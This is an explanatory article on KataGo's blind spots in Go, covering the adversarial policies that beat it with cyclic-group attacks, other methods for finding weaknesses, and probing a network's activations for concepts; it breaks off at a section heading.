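# Does understanding a superhuman game-playing AI help to find and fix its blind spots?

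## Superhuman Go programs, their blind spots, and what counts as understanding them

Go is a board game in which two players compete to surround more of the board. Computer programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017, and KataGo, a free program, is now much stronger than any human. But it has blind spots, which are kinds of position that it consistently misjudges badly, although much weaker players judge them correctly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to most amateurs.

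KataGo is built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training rather than from a programmer, so nobody can find its mistakes by reading the source code. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a network computes, partly in the hope of finding a capable system's weaknesses before an opponent does. Go is a good test of that hope because experts can usually work out which assessment of a position is right, and because KataGo's developers publish its networks, including saved versions, or checkpoints, from throughout its training.

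### The game

Players take turns placing a black or white stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and stones do not move afterwards. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and an empty point next to a group is a liberty. Whoever fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can play into an eye only if that stone takes the group's last liberty, so a group with two real eyes is permanently safe, because filling either one would leave the other open. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group that cannot avoid capture dead. When two neighbouring opposing groups both lack two eyes, they may end up in a capturing race, in which each side tries to fill the other's liberties first. In simple cases, counting liberties shows who will win.

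In a false eye, the surrounding stones are not securely connected, so the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the eye. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's author, David Wu, explains the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four diagonal points around it. The rule fails for a cyclic group, one that loops round and joins itself. In the shape that players call a two-headed dragon, the loop closes through two eyes that both look false, but the group lives because each stretch of stones borders both eyes and so always keeps two liberties.

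Captures can also repeat. In a ko, the players could keep capturing single stones from each other forever, so the ko rule forbids an immediate recapture that would restore the previous position. The player must first move elsewhere, usually making a threat that the opponent needs to answer. Superko rules prevent longer cycles by forbidding moves that recreate any earlier position of the whole board. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on the history of the game as well as the current position.

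A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly reduces the defender's stones to one liberty and the defender extends each time to get two. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures them. The chase fails if the defender already has a stone in the path, so a stone on the far side of the board can decide a fight that looks local.

A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row normally end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones and the empty points that only it surrounds, and White receives some extra points for moving second. People usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version for computers that has no such step and counts every stone still on the board as alive. Under these rules, a player who passes too early can lose territory to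 stones that any human would call dead.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network takes in a position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, roughly its estimated chance of being the best move. The value head estimates each side's chance of winning. KataGo plays well using these outputs without any search, though how well is a little unclear. Wang and colleagues describe the strongest network of the time as competitive with top professionals in one passage and as comparable to a top-100 European player in another.

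Search makes it much stronger. KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current board and walks down the tree, choosing at every position the move a with the highest score. In its standard form the score is

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average win estimate over the positions already examined after move a, P(a) is the policy head's probability for that move, N is the number of visits to the position so far, n(a) is the number of those that went to move a, and c is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well, and the right-hand term favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages for the moves that led there. This counts as one visit. After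 a set number of visits, the program generally plays the move that was visited most.

The formula also shows why search does not correct every error of the network. With c = 1 and 400 visits, an untried move with a policy probability of 0.30 gets a bonus of 6, so the search tries it promptly. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.02, equivalent to two percentage points of win rate, and may go untried for a very long time. If the value head also misjudges the positions that follow, the search has to read on until the error becomes obvious, which can mean all the way to the capture. More visits help, but the network still guides which moves the search examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits a move is already much stronger than the best human players.

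KataGo trains by playing against itself, searching at each move. The network plays better with search than alone, and the policy head learns to reproduce the outcome of the search, while the value head learns to predict who won. The improved network then makes the search better, which produces better games to learn from. Wu's first version beat the older programs ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after training for the equivalent of 513 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. The networks that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days.

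Some details of KataGo's design matter for anyone who wants to study how the network works internally. In AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose method KataGo extends, each point on the board received information only from its neighbours in each layer, so information needed many layers to travel from one corner to another. Wu added global pooling, which gathers information from the whole board within one layer. KataGo also gets hand-made inputs, including a map of the stones that a ladder would capture, and has extra outputs, including a forecast of who will own each point at the end of the game. These outputs speed up training and play no part in choosing moves, but the ownership forecast also shows researchers, point by point, which groups the network predicts will survive.

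### Why rare positions get little training

Training lowers the network's average error over the positions that occur in self-play. If a shape appears in one position out of a million, getting it completely wrong adds only about a millionth of the largest possible error to that average. Almost any small improvement in ordinary positions reduces the average more than fixing that shape would.

Self-play makes this worse in one respect, because both players are the same network and share its mistakes. If the network misjudges a doomed group as safe, neither side is likely to attack or defend it, so the result of the game doesn't correct the mistake. But Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find the easy exploits, and the program learns to counter them. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training uses a finite number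 of games and has no such proof, so the errors that survive are mostly those that self-play rarely encounters.

Cyclic groups seem to be a case of this. In the conversation that Go Magic adapted from the All Things Go podcast, Wu said that such groups probably appear in the training games, but very rarely, and that the network applies habits to them that work for ordinary groups, such as the rule of thumb about false eyes. Wu added that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake by default. The account is sensible, but rarity cannot fully explain the mistake, because nearly every position in a long game of Go is new to the network, and it judges most of them very well. A full explanation must also show why the network generalises correctly to so many unfamiliar boards but wrongly to these.

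### What "superhuman" means

Calling a Go program superhuman is a claim about its results against people. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo. These results are good evidence of average strength but provide little evidence about the worst case, because the professionals played ordinary Go rather than looking for positions that the program misreads.

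It also doesn't show how close the program is to perfect play. Nobody knows what perfect play is on a full-sized board, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Wu believes that the largest board with a full proof of best play is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6.

Ratings hide blind spots because rating players with a single number means assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will usually beat C. One earlier argument was that games like Go fit this assumption better as players improve. Wang and colleagues found a clear exception at the superhuman level. They trained an adversary, which is an agent trained only to beat one fixed opponent (the victim), in this case KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary's main strategy is to lure KataGo into losing a large cyclic group, and it is simple enough for human experts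 to learn and use without a computer.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul, receiving a two-stone handicap in every game. Humans have not caught up with the program, though some reports made it sound as if they had. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, put the value of the two stones at about 17 points. It also noted that Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

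Even so, Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026), *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third was 99%, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞. Shin started each game that far ahead and still lost one of three, and is therefore the weaker player. Lee Se-dol, who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, recalled in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he had lost to AI programs even with the same two-stone handicap.

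PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. That is wrong, since people had already beaten it without a handicap by copying the adversary. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), also from Segye Ilbo, makes a narrower claim that holds up better, calling him the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap.

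The two kinds of victory have little in common. According to 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), Shin planned to avoid fights and play for territory, that is, to keep as much of his head start as possible. That takes the strength of a world champion. The cyclic strategy requires no head start and much less skill, and it works because KataGo misjudges certain positions.

### Three levels of understanding

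People can mean quite different things when they say that they understand such an error.

Understanding a Go program may mean describing its behaviour. A researcher shows the program positions, records its moves and win estimates, and works out which features bring on the mistake. The most precise way to do this is with minimal pairs, which are two positions that differ in only one feature, such as whether a ring of stones is closed. If the estimate is right for the open ring and wrong for the closed one, then closing the ring helps cause the mistake. This can be enough to beat the program, but it doesn't explain how the network processes the ring.

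Researchers can look for concepts in a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the board to its output. KataGo's activations are arranged in channels, board-shaped grids with one number for each point. A researcher can train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept such as "this group is alive" from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain the information in some form, but the network may not use it, and the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. A failed probe is even harder to interpret, because the information could be there in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

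Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out what it uses. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one position, replaces some of its activations with those from another position, and checks whether the judgement changes. If copying a few channels from the run on the open ring into the run on the closed ring corrects the win estimate, those channels help cause the error. A mechanistic explanation builds on many such results to describe which internal computations produce the behaviour. Patching can put the network in a state that no real board would produce, so researchers should check that the same effect appears across many pairs of positions and with different kinds of patch.

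### Four uses, and the evidence for each

Deeper understanding is not necessarily more useful. After AlphaGo lost a game to Lee in 2016, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis told reporters that the defeat would help the team identify weaknesses in the program (Fortune, 2016). Developers can learn from a loss without examining the network's internals, so interpretability should be judged by what it adds to playing, losing and retraining, which may differ from one use to another.

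Prediction is the hardest to fake. Researchers would study the network, name a class of positions that it should misjudge, and only then test them. The order matters because it is easy to find an explanation that fits a known failure. Wu's remark about false eyes would have been an impressive forecast if someone had made it before the attack, but as far as the interview shows, it interprets a failure already found. Anyone might guess that a strong program is weak in strange positions, so a fair test should check whether the forecast does better than a selection of merely unusual boards, or than an adversary trained with the same resources. The researchers should also publish their failed predictions along with the successful ones.

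An explanation of an error has to hold up when researchers intervene on the network. Changing the computation that supposedly causes the error should remove it, and inducing that computation in a position the program handles correctly should produce the error. Similar changes elsewhere in the network should have neither effect. The explanation should also hold for positions not used to find it, including some that look different on the board but should trigger the same mechanism. It can meet these requirements without helping anyone fix the error.

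Engineers can try to fix a blind spot without knowing the mechanism behind it. Wu says that adding hand-made examples of cyclic groups to the training data corrected the vast majority of the positions that KataGo used to get wrong, though particular configurations still defeat it. That fix required only a description of the failure. Understanding the program's internals helps with repair only if it leads to a fix that works better, takes fewer resources or generalizes further than this one. Fixes have to be tested with an adaptive attack, one trained afresh against the repaired program, because blocking the old attack may simply move the weakness elsewhere. The repaired program should also still play good Go.

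Testing against adversaries cannot guarantee that a network is free of a blind spot. A winning adversary gives a lower bound on how much the best possible opponent could exploit the victim, but a failed one shows only that this search found nothing within its budget. To support a guarantee, an account of the network would have to yield a statement about every position in a stated class, together with a proof or an exhaustive check. One such statement would be that the value head never rates a doomed cyclic group as safe when the ring is shorter than a certain length. Wu's description of the remaining errors suggests that this would be hard to establish. Capturing races alone combine different numbers of liberties, shared liberties, eyes of different sizes, kos and sometimes three or four groups, and one combination that the network misjudges is enough to make the statement false.

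## Finding a blind spot by play and by test positions

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's blind spots by playing against it. Their method could give the network any position and read its outputs, as anyone who can run a copy of the program can. It never used the weights, the numerical settings that the network had learned. The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so KataGo did not learn from its defeats.

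An adversary could win under these conditions simply by playing better Go. A program trained for longer than KataGo, or allowed to search much deeper, would probably beat KataGo without exposing any particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computing the adversary used and checked whether it lost to players whom KataGo would easily beat.

### Training against a frozen victim

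KataGo learns from games against itself, but the adversary learned from games against KataGo, a method Wang and colleagues call victim-play. The adversary trained only on positions from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo's moves, not to imitate them.

The adversary also needed a different tree search, because an ordinary one assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way as the searching program. That is a bad assumption for a program that wins by exploiting mistakes it would not make itself. The adversary's search chooses its own moves with the usual scoring formula, but on the victim's turns it runs the victim's network and draws a move at random from the policy head's probabilities. Suppose that KataGo's policy head gives 90% to a pointless move elsewhere and 10% to the one move that rescues a group in danger. About nine in ten of the continuations that the adversary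 examines will then leave the group in danger, so the attack looks promising. An ordinary search would assume that KataGo makes the rescuing move, and would therefore reject the attack.

This predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search, but less well when it searches, because the search may find a saving move. Wang and colleagues built a more accurate version that runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns inside the adversary's tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, one move could take over two million visits, so they used the simpler version for training.

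The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels, against 40 blocks and 256 channels in the strongest victim, and it started from random settings. A random player loses every game to KataGo, so the results alone would teach it almost nothing. It could still learn from lost games through KataGo's extra training targets, such as the ownership forecast. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum in which the adversary first faced early, weak checkpoints of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one once it won more than half its games. In their longer training run, the adversary then faced the strongest network with 2 visits a move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. It had to win three quarters of its games to advance through these stages.

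### The passing trick

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training it took 20.4 days on a single V100 processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train that network. The adversary secures a corner, scatters hopeless stones across the rest of the board, and waits for KataGo to pass. Then it passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo gets no points for the empty areas around the scattered stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, the network predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

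Many Go players thought this was cheating, since people would have removed those stones before counting. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the same objection in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* and said that the adversary loses to KataGo if the game is judged realistically. Wang answered in an online discussion that KataGo had trained under these rules, so it had every chance to learn the technicality. The experimenters had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass in a more human way.

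As Wang argues, this is an error under the program's own rules, but a shallow one. When KataGo used 8 visits a move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. The more compute-intensive search raised it to 88%, but at 16 visits even that version won only 8% of games, and from 32 visits on the attack no longer worked. A hand-written rule against premature passing stopped it altogether. Wang and colleagues added this rule to KataGo and attacked again.

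### The cyclic attack

The new adversary's strategy, which made the work famous, is to capture large cyclic groups. In the games below, the adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
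| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The attack works with and without the passing rule, so it does not depend on a side effect of the patch. The figures for very deep search are less precise. With 36 wins in 50 games, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%, and the difference between one million and ten million visits may be chance. Even so, ten million visits is far beyond normal use, since it takes more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer.

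Training this adversary took 2,223 V100-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Most of that went on KataGo's searches late in the curriculum, and the adversary played only about one million games, compared with 56.6 million for KataGo. A version saved when the adversary had used 7.6% as much computing as KataGo's training already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits, and one saved at 4.7% won 65%. An attacker willing to accept a lower win rate could have found the blind spot with perhaps a third of the computing.

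The adversary used other attacks before it settled on cyclic groups. A Go expert on the team sampled games from throughout its training and could make out no strategy in the early wins. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was surrounding large groups that had few liberties left and filling the area with kos and with stones that KataGo could capture at once. KataGo often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups. This attack beat the network alone but almost never worked at 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps the adversary mostly went for cyclic groups, but it didn't begin to win consistently against deeper search until near 500 million. So KataGo's network had more than one weakness, and the curriculum selected the one that search was worst at correcting.

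### One game, move by move

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits a move and the passing rule, and the adversary played White.

White's opening is poor. Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human playing Black would also be well ahead. At move 20, White starts to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By ordinary judgement these stones are dead. White's other moves mostly stay on the second and third lines from the edge, and Black comes to dominate the centre. The researchers suspect that this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it leaves many of White's moves unanswered.

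At move 74, White begins to use the dead-looking stones. Black's stones in the upper left gradually form a ring around them, and over more than a hundred moves White builds a second, looser ring around Black's. At move 189, Black can still save the ring and win by a huge margin with a simple move that someone who had played Go for a few months might find. KataGo plays somewhere else, and after that nothing can save the group. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black cannot recover.

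In most of these games, KataGo's win estimate stays above 99% until very late, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. In the sample that the research organisation FAR AI published in *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary's eight wins at 4,096 visits were by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and its two losses were by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The margins are large because the adversary gives up most of the board to capture the ring, and it loses heavily if the capture fails.

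KataGo's few wins are weak evidence that it detected the danger. Wang and colleagues examined ten of them, and each contained a complete ring or one missing a single stone. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or a move later but let it escape, in some cases because it predicted KataGo's reply as if KataGo did not search. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, usually with moves that a player with a big lead might make anyway to tidy up.

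### How much more search helps

Unlimited search would remove every blind spot, since it would read each line of play to the end. To test realistic amounts of search, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a wrong move in all ten with 1,600 visits. It ranked a correct move first in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000, and eight with 500,000.

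The fully trained adversary, however, sets deeper traps. In 25 wins by the earlier version, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 wins by the final version against KataGo with ten million visits, it came after 8.4. Those two extra moves make the capture much harder for the search to find. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with one million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

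These are small samples of hand-picked positions from games that KataGo lost, so they are weak evidence of how often KataGo would fail at a billion visits in general. But together with the win rates, they suggest that extra search makes KataGo harder to beat without removing the blind spot, because an adversary can train against the extra search. The adversary itself gains little from more search. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best when it used between 128 and 600 visits.

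### Beginners beat the adversary

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat both adversaries. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he won by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the cyclic adversary and by more than 250 points each time against the passing adversary. The team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

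So the adversary beats KataGo without being the stronger player. The test against humans wasn't perfectly fair, because the adversary used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. The researchers doubt that more accurate predictions would have changed the result, because their adversaries often do badly even against other checkpoints of KataGo, but they did not test this.

### Other programs and human attackers

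To test whether the weakness was specific to one network, Wang and colleagues played the same adversary, with no further training, against two independently trained programs, both searching deeply enough to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). A 17 kyu player would normally win none. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so it is unclear whether its win rates were low because it mispredicted those moves or because these programs misjudge cyclic groups less badly.

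Games played by a human largely settle that. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits a move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. In the remaining game Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones, whereas Shin Jin-seo received two in the 2026 match. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, calls Pelrine an amateur, while Wang and colleagues say "expert". Both can be true, because the strongest amateurs are far better than casual players.

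In the human version of the attack, the attacker sets up a small group for the program to surround, surrounds the program's surrounding stones, and makes their capture certain before the program defends them. Meanwhile, the attacker needs to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that the attacker should carry on even if a count of liberties suggests the capturing race is being lost, because the program will often spend its turns on small, slack moves elsewhere.

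The essay's author doubted that the ring could fully explain the blind spot, since KataGo copes with simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu, KataGo's author, replied that the ring must be what matters, because the program solves such problems when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one.

According to FAR AI, other people have since used cyclic attacks against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as well as the programs already mentioned. The adversary had found a kind of position that people can describe in a sentence. A sequence of moves that happened to confuse one network would not carry over to other programs, and a person could not learn it from game records and adapt it to new opponents.

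### What was known before the attack

David Wu, for one, had already described this blind spot. Posting as lightvector in the thread *Ars Technica article about go* on the Go forum Life in 19x19, Wu recalled testing ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and finding that both had great trouble with cyclic groups. Wu said people knew by then that programs of this type often misread two-headed dragons, much as they misread ladders. Wu also suggested that the network goes round the ring and counts the same liberties or eyes repeatedly.

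Wu wrote this after the attack, but it fits what the attackers say. Wang and colleagues report that they learned of the weakness only after training the cyclic adversary, and that nobody had known a player could exploit it consistently. Their project had started from a different kind of test position, which one of them built by hand. Black can win by connecting a chain of groups, answering each attempt to cut them, which is easy for a person. When KataGo plays both sides, it loses as Black 40% of the time. But the position looks nothing like a real game, and no sensible opponent would let it arise.

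Test positions revealed the error before play made clear how much it mattered. The program misreads a rare shape, and the adversary showed that an opponent can make that shape come up in nearly every game. If the shape hardly ever came up, a developer would have little reason to worry about the error.

KataGo's developers had dealt with several better-known weaknesses by hand. Besides the map of ladders, they gave the network a count of liberties as an input and added many variations of one notoriously complicated opening to its training. Cyclic groups were harder to handle this way because, as lightvector pointed out, professional games contain too few examples to train on, but the adversary could produce many. Neither the developers' changes nor the adversary's examples required anyone to examine the network's activations.

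### Learning the best response

Other researchers have searched for weaknesses from outside, using methods that differ in how much effort they take and which weaknesses they miss. The method closest to victim-play appears in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), by Timbers, Bard and colleagues, who did most of the work at DeepMind. The paper starts from the fact that a game against a frozen opponent is a one-player learning problem whose solution is the best possible response to that opponent.

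The result can be stated as a bound. Score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and let the players share the two colours equally. An agent's exploitability is then the average score of the best possible opponent against it, so any actual opponent that wins a fraction w of its games shows that

exploitability ≥ 2w − 1

If the colours were evenly split, the cyclic adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. At ten million visits, a 72% win rate gives a lower bound of 0.44. A win rate below one half gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative because exploitability can't be less than zero. The 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero therefore proves nothing about exploitability in this sense, but it is still good evidence of a blind spot because the player that won those games was so weak.

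Timbers and colleagues checked their method on games small enough to solve exactly, where it recovered about 95% or more of the true exploitability of agents that played close to optimally. In Go, they attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value head had been trained. One version won only 23% of its games against the other but was harder to exploit. Its adversary won about 20% of the time, while the stronger version's adversary won 40%. Choosing between programs by having them play each other can therefore pick the less robust one.

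Those figures come from training against AlphaZero at its full 800 visits from the start. When the researchers increased the victim's visits in stages, beginning at 1, the results rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same training curves as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search, but only 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that this AlphaZero's strength was between that of a top-300 professional and slightly superhuman. It is hard to be more precise because the program is proprietary and never played a human or KataGo.

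Each experiment needed roughly 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to generate games and 4 older chips for training. The method produces a numerical result and a set of games, but it doesn't identify what the victim is getting wrong. For Go, the article reports win rates but doesn't describe the losing positions. In the KataGo work, people had to study the games to find that rings were the problem.

### Adding meaningless stones

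Lan and colleagues searched directly for positions that the program handles badly, without using an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that make no difference, usually inside territory that one side already owned. An altered position counts as a failure if the program makes a mistake there that it didn't make before and that is obvious to an amateur.

KataGo itself, run with 800 visits, served as the judge of which stones are meaningless and which moves are mistakes. A stone counts as meaningless if playing it changes the judge's win estimate by no more than 0.1 compared with passing. In the attack on the value head, the tested program's estimate for the altered position must differ from the judge's by at least 0.5, while the judge's estimates for the original and altered positions differ by at most 0.1. The program's estimate for the altered position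 must therefore be at least 0.4 away from the judge's estimate for the original, which is already known. An average game offers about 600,000 altered positions, and this quick check discards over 99% of the candidates before the slow judge has to evaluate them.

In 92% of the games, two added stones were enough to make KataGo's network, without search, choose a losing move in at least one position. At 50 visits, the attack succeeded in 68% of 19 AlphaGo Zero games. (The abstract gives 58%, but the results table lists that as the rate for misleading the win estimate.) Attacking the 50-visit program took nearly 42,000 evaluations by the judge per game, compared with under 700 for the network alone.

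Three amateurs checked 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could confirm all of the mistakes made by networks without search, but only 70% of those made with search, because errors that remain after a search tend to be subtler.

The main weakness of the method is that players may be unable to reach these positions. Lan and colleagues say they could not steer a program into them. Wang and colleagues add that KataGo's network receives the recent moves as input, so an inserted stone implies that KataGo has just chosen a strange move. That criticism seems fair, because Lan and colleagues themselves found that many failures came from the network relying too heavily on the last move. When they averaged the policy head's output with its output for a reordered move history, the method's success rate with one added stone fell from 84%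 to 58%.

Using KataGo as the judge can also leave errors undetected. A judge with 800 visits can expose errors that disappear by 800 visits, but the cyclic error persists at 4,096 visits and far beyond, so the judge would probably make the same error and pass the position as sound. Lan and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the judge the best move from the original position, but that doesn't help if the judge was wrong about the original position too.

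### Checking for contradictions

In chess, some of a program's errors can be found without a judge who knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of positions that must have equal values. For example, rotating the board doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling. If a program gives the original and rotated positions different values, at least one of those values is wrong.

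Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, at 400 visits a position. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 random positions without pawns (0.09%). The researchers also compared the evaluation before and after the program's own recommended move, which should barely change it. It changed by more than 0.5 in 0.03% of 400,000 positions, mostly from real games. In one position from a master-level game, the recommended move was a blunder that cut the player's estimated chance of winning from 68% to 0.

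Here too, more search helped only gradually, with eight times as many visits reducing the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most inconsistent positions found so far, found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did, but fewer small ones.

These checks take little computation. The rotation test needs no training and about 640 million visits in all, as many as KataGo would use for 64 moves at ten million visits each. But the checks can only catch a program that contradicts itself, and Fluri and colleagues warn that passing them does not show that a program is free of errors. For example, a network that overrates a doomed cyclic group in Go will probably overrate it just as much when the board is turned by 90 degrees. Comparing the evaluation before and after each recommended move would work better, but only late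 in the game, because KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% while the group is being surrounded, and the contradiction appears when the capture is a move or two away.

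## Looking for missing concepts with probes

The searches described so far compared a program's moves and win estimates with better ones, or with each other. With probes, a researcher could instead list the concepts that a good player relies on, try to read each one from the network's activations, and treat those that don't show up as likely weaknesses, perhaps before any opponent exploits them. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes on a superhuman chess program in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, before Wang and colleagues published the cyclic attack.

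### Fitting a probe and checking it

The researcher first defines the concept as a rule that gives every position a value. The value can be yes or no, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or a number, such as how many liberties a group has. A computer labels thousands of positions by this rule, runs the network on each of them, and stores the activations z from one layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those activations:

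g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until g(z) is close to the concept's value c. (For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the sum into a probability.) McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that minimised

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

The second term, whose strength λ the researcher sets, penalises every weight that isn't zero. One layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, and a probe that could use all of them freely would fit many patterns by coincidence. For the same reason, the probe's score has to come from positions outside its training data. For a numerical concept the usual score is

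r² = 1 − [sum of (c − g(z))²] / [sum of (c − average c)²]

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, z₁ and z₂, and a probe uses them to estimate the number of liberties of the largest group. Training produced the probe g = 2z₁ − z₂ + 1, and the test set has four positions.

| Position | z₁ | z₂ | True liberties | Probe's prediction |
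| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The squared errors add up to 2. The true values average 5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 20, so r² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.90.

Whether 0.90 is impressive depends on how well the probe would do without the network. KataGo's input already includes a count of liberties, so a probe on the raw input might do just as well, and then the score wouldn't be evidence of what the network has learned. To test for this, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw chess position. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the method couldn't fit arbitrary targets. Another common control is to train the probes on a copy of the network with random weights.

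Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used a control that suits board games particularly well. They scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the shapes that matter in the game. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on scrambled ones. A probe that scores 95% on real boards and 70% on scrambled ones has a selectivity of 25 points.

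All of these controls guard against a probe that succeeds too easily. They don't help much with a probe that fails, which is the result someone searching for missing concepts is looking for. A probe can miss even information in a simple form if the network spreads it over so many activations that the penalty on the probe's weights keeps the probe from using it.

The controls also don't rule out a probe that detects only a correlate of the concept. A ring of stones needs many stones, so a probe for whether a group closes on itself might just detect large groups, unless the counterexamples are equally large groups with a gap. To find out whether the network uses the concept, the researcher has to intervene on the activations, or at least give the program positions in which it can succeed only by applying the concept. McGrath and colleagues discuss interventions but did not carry them out.

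### What a missing concept means

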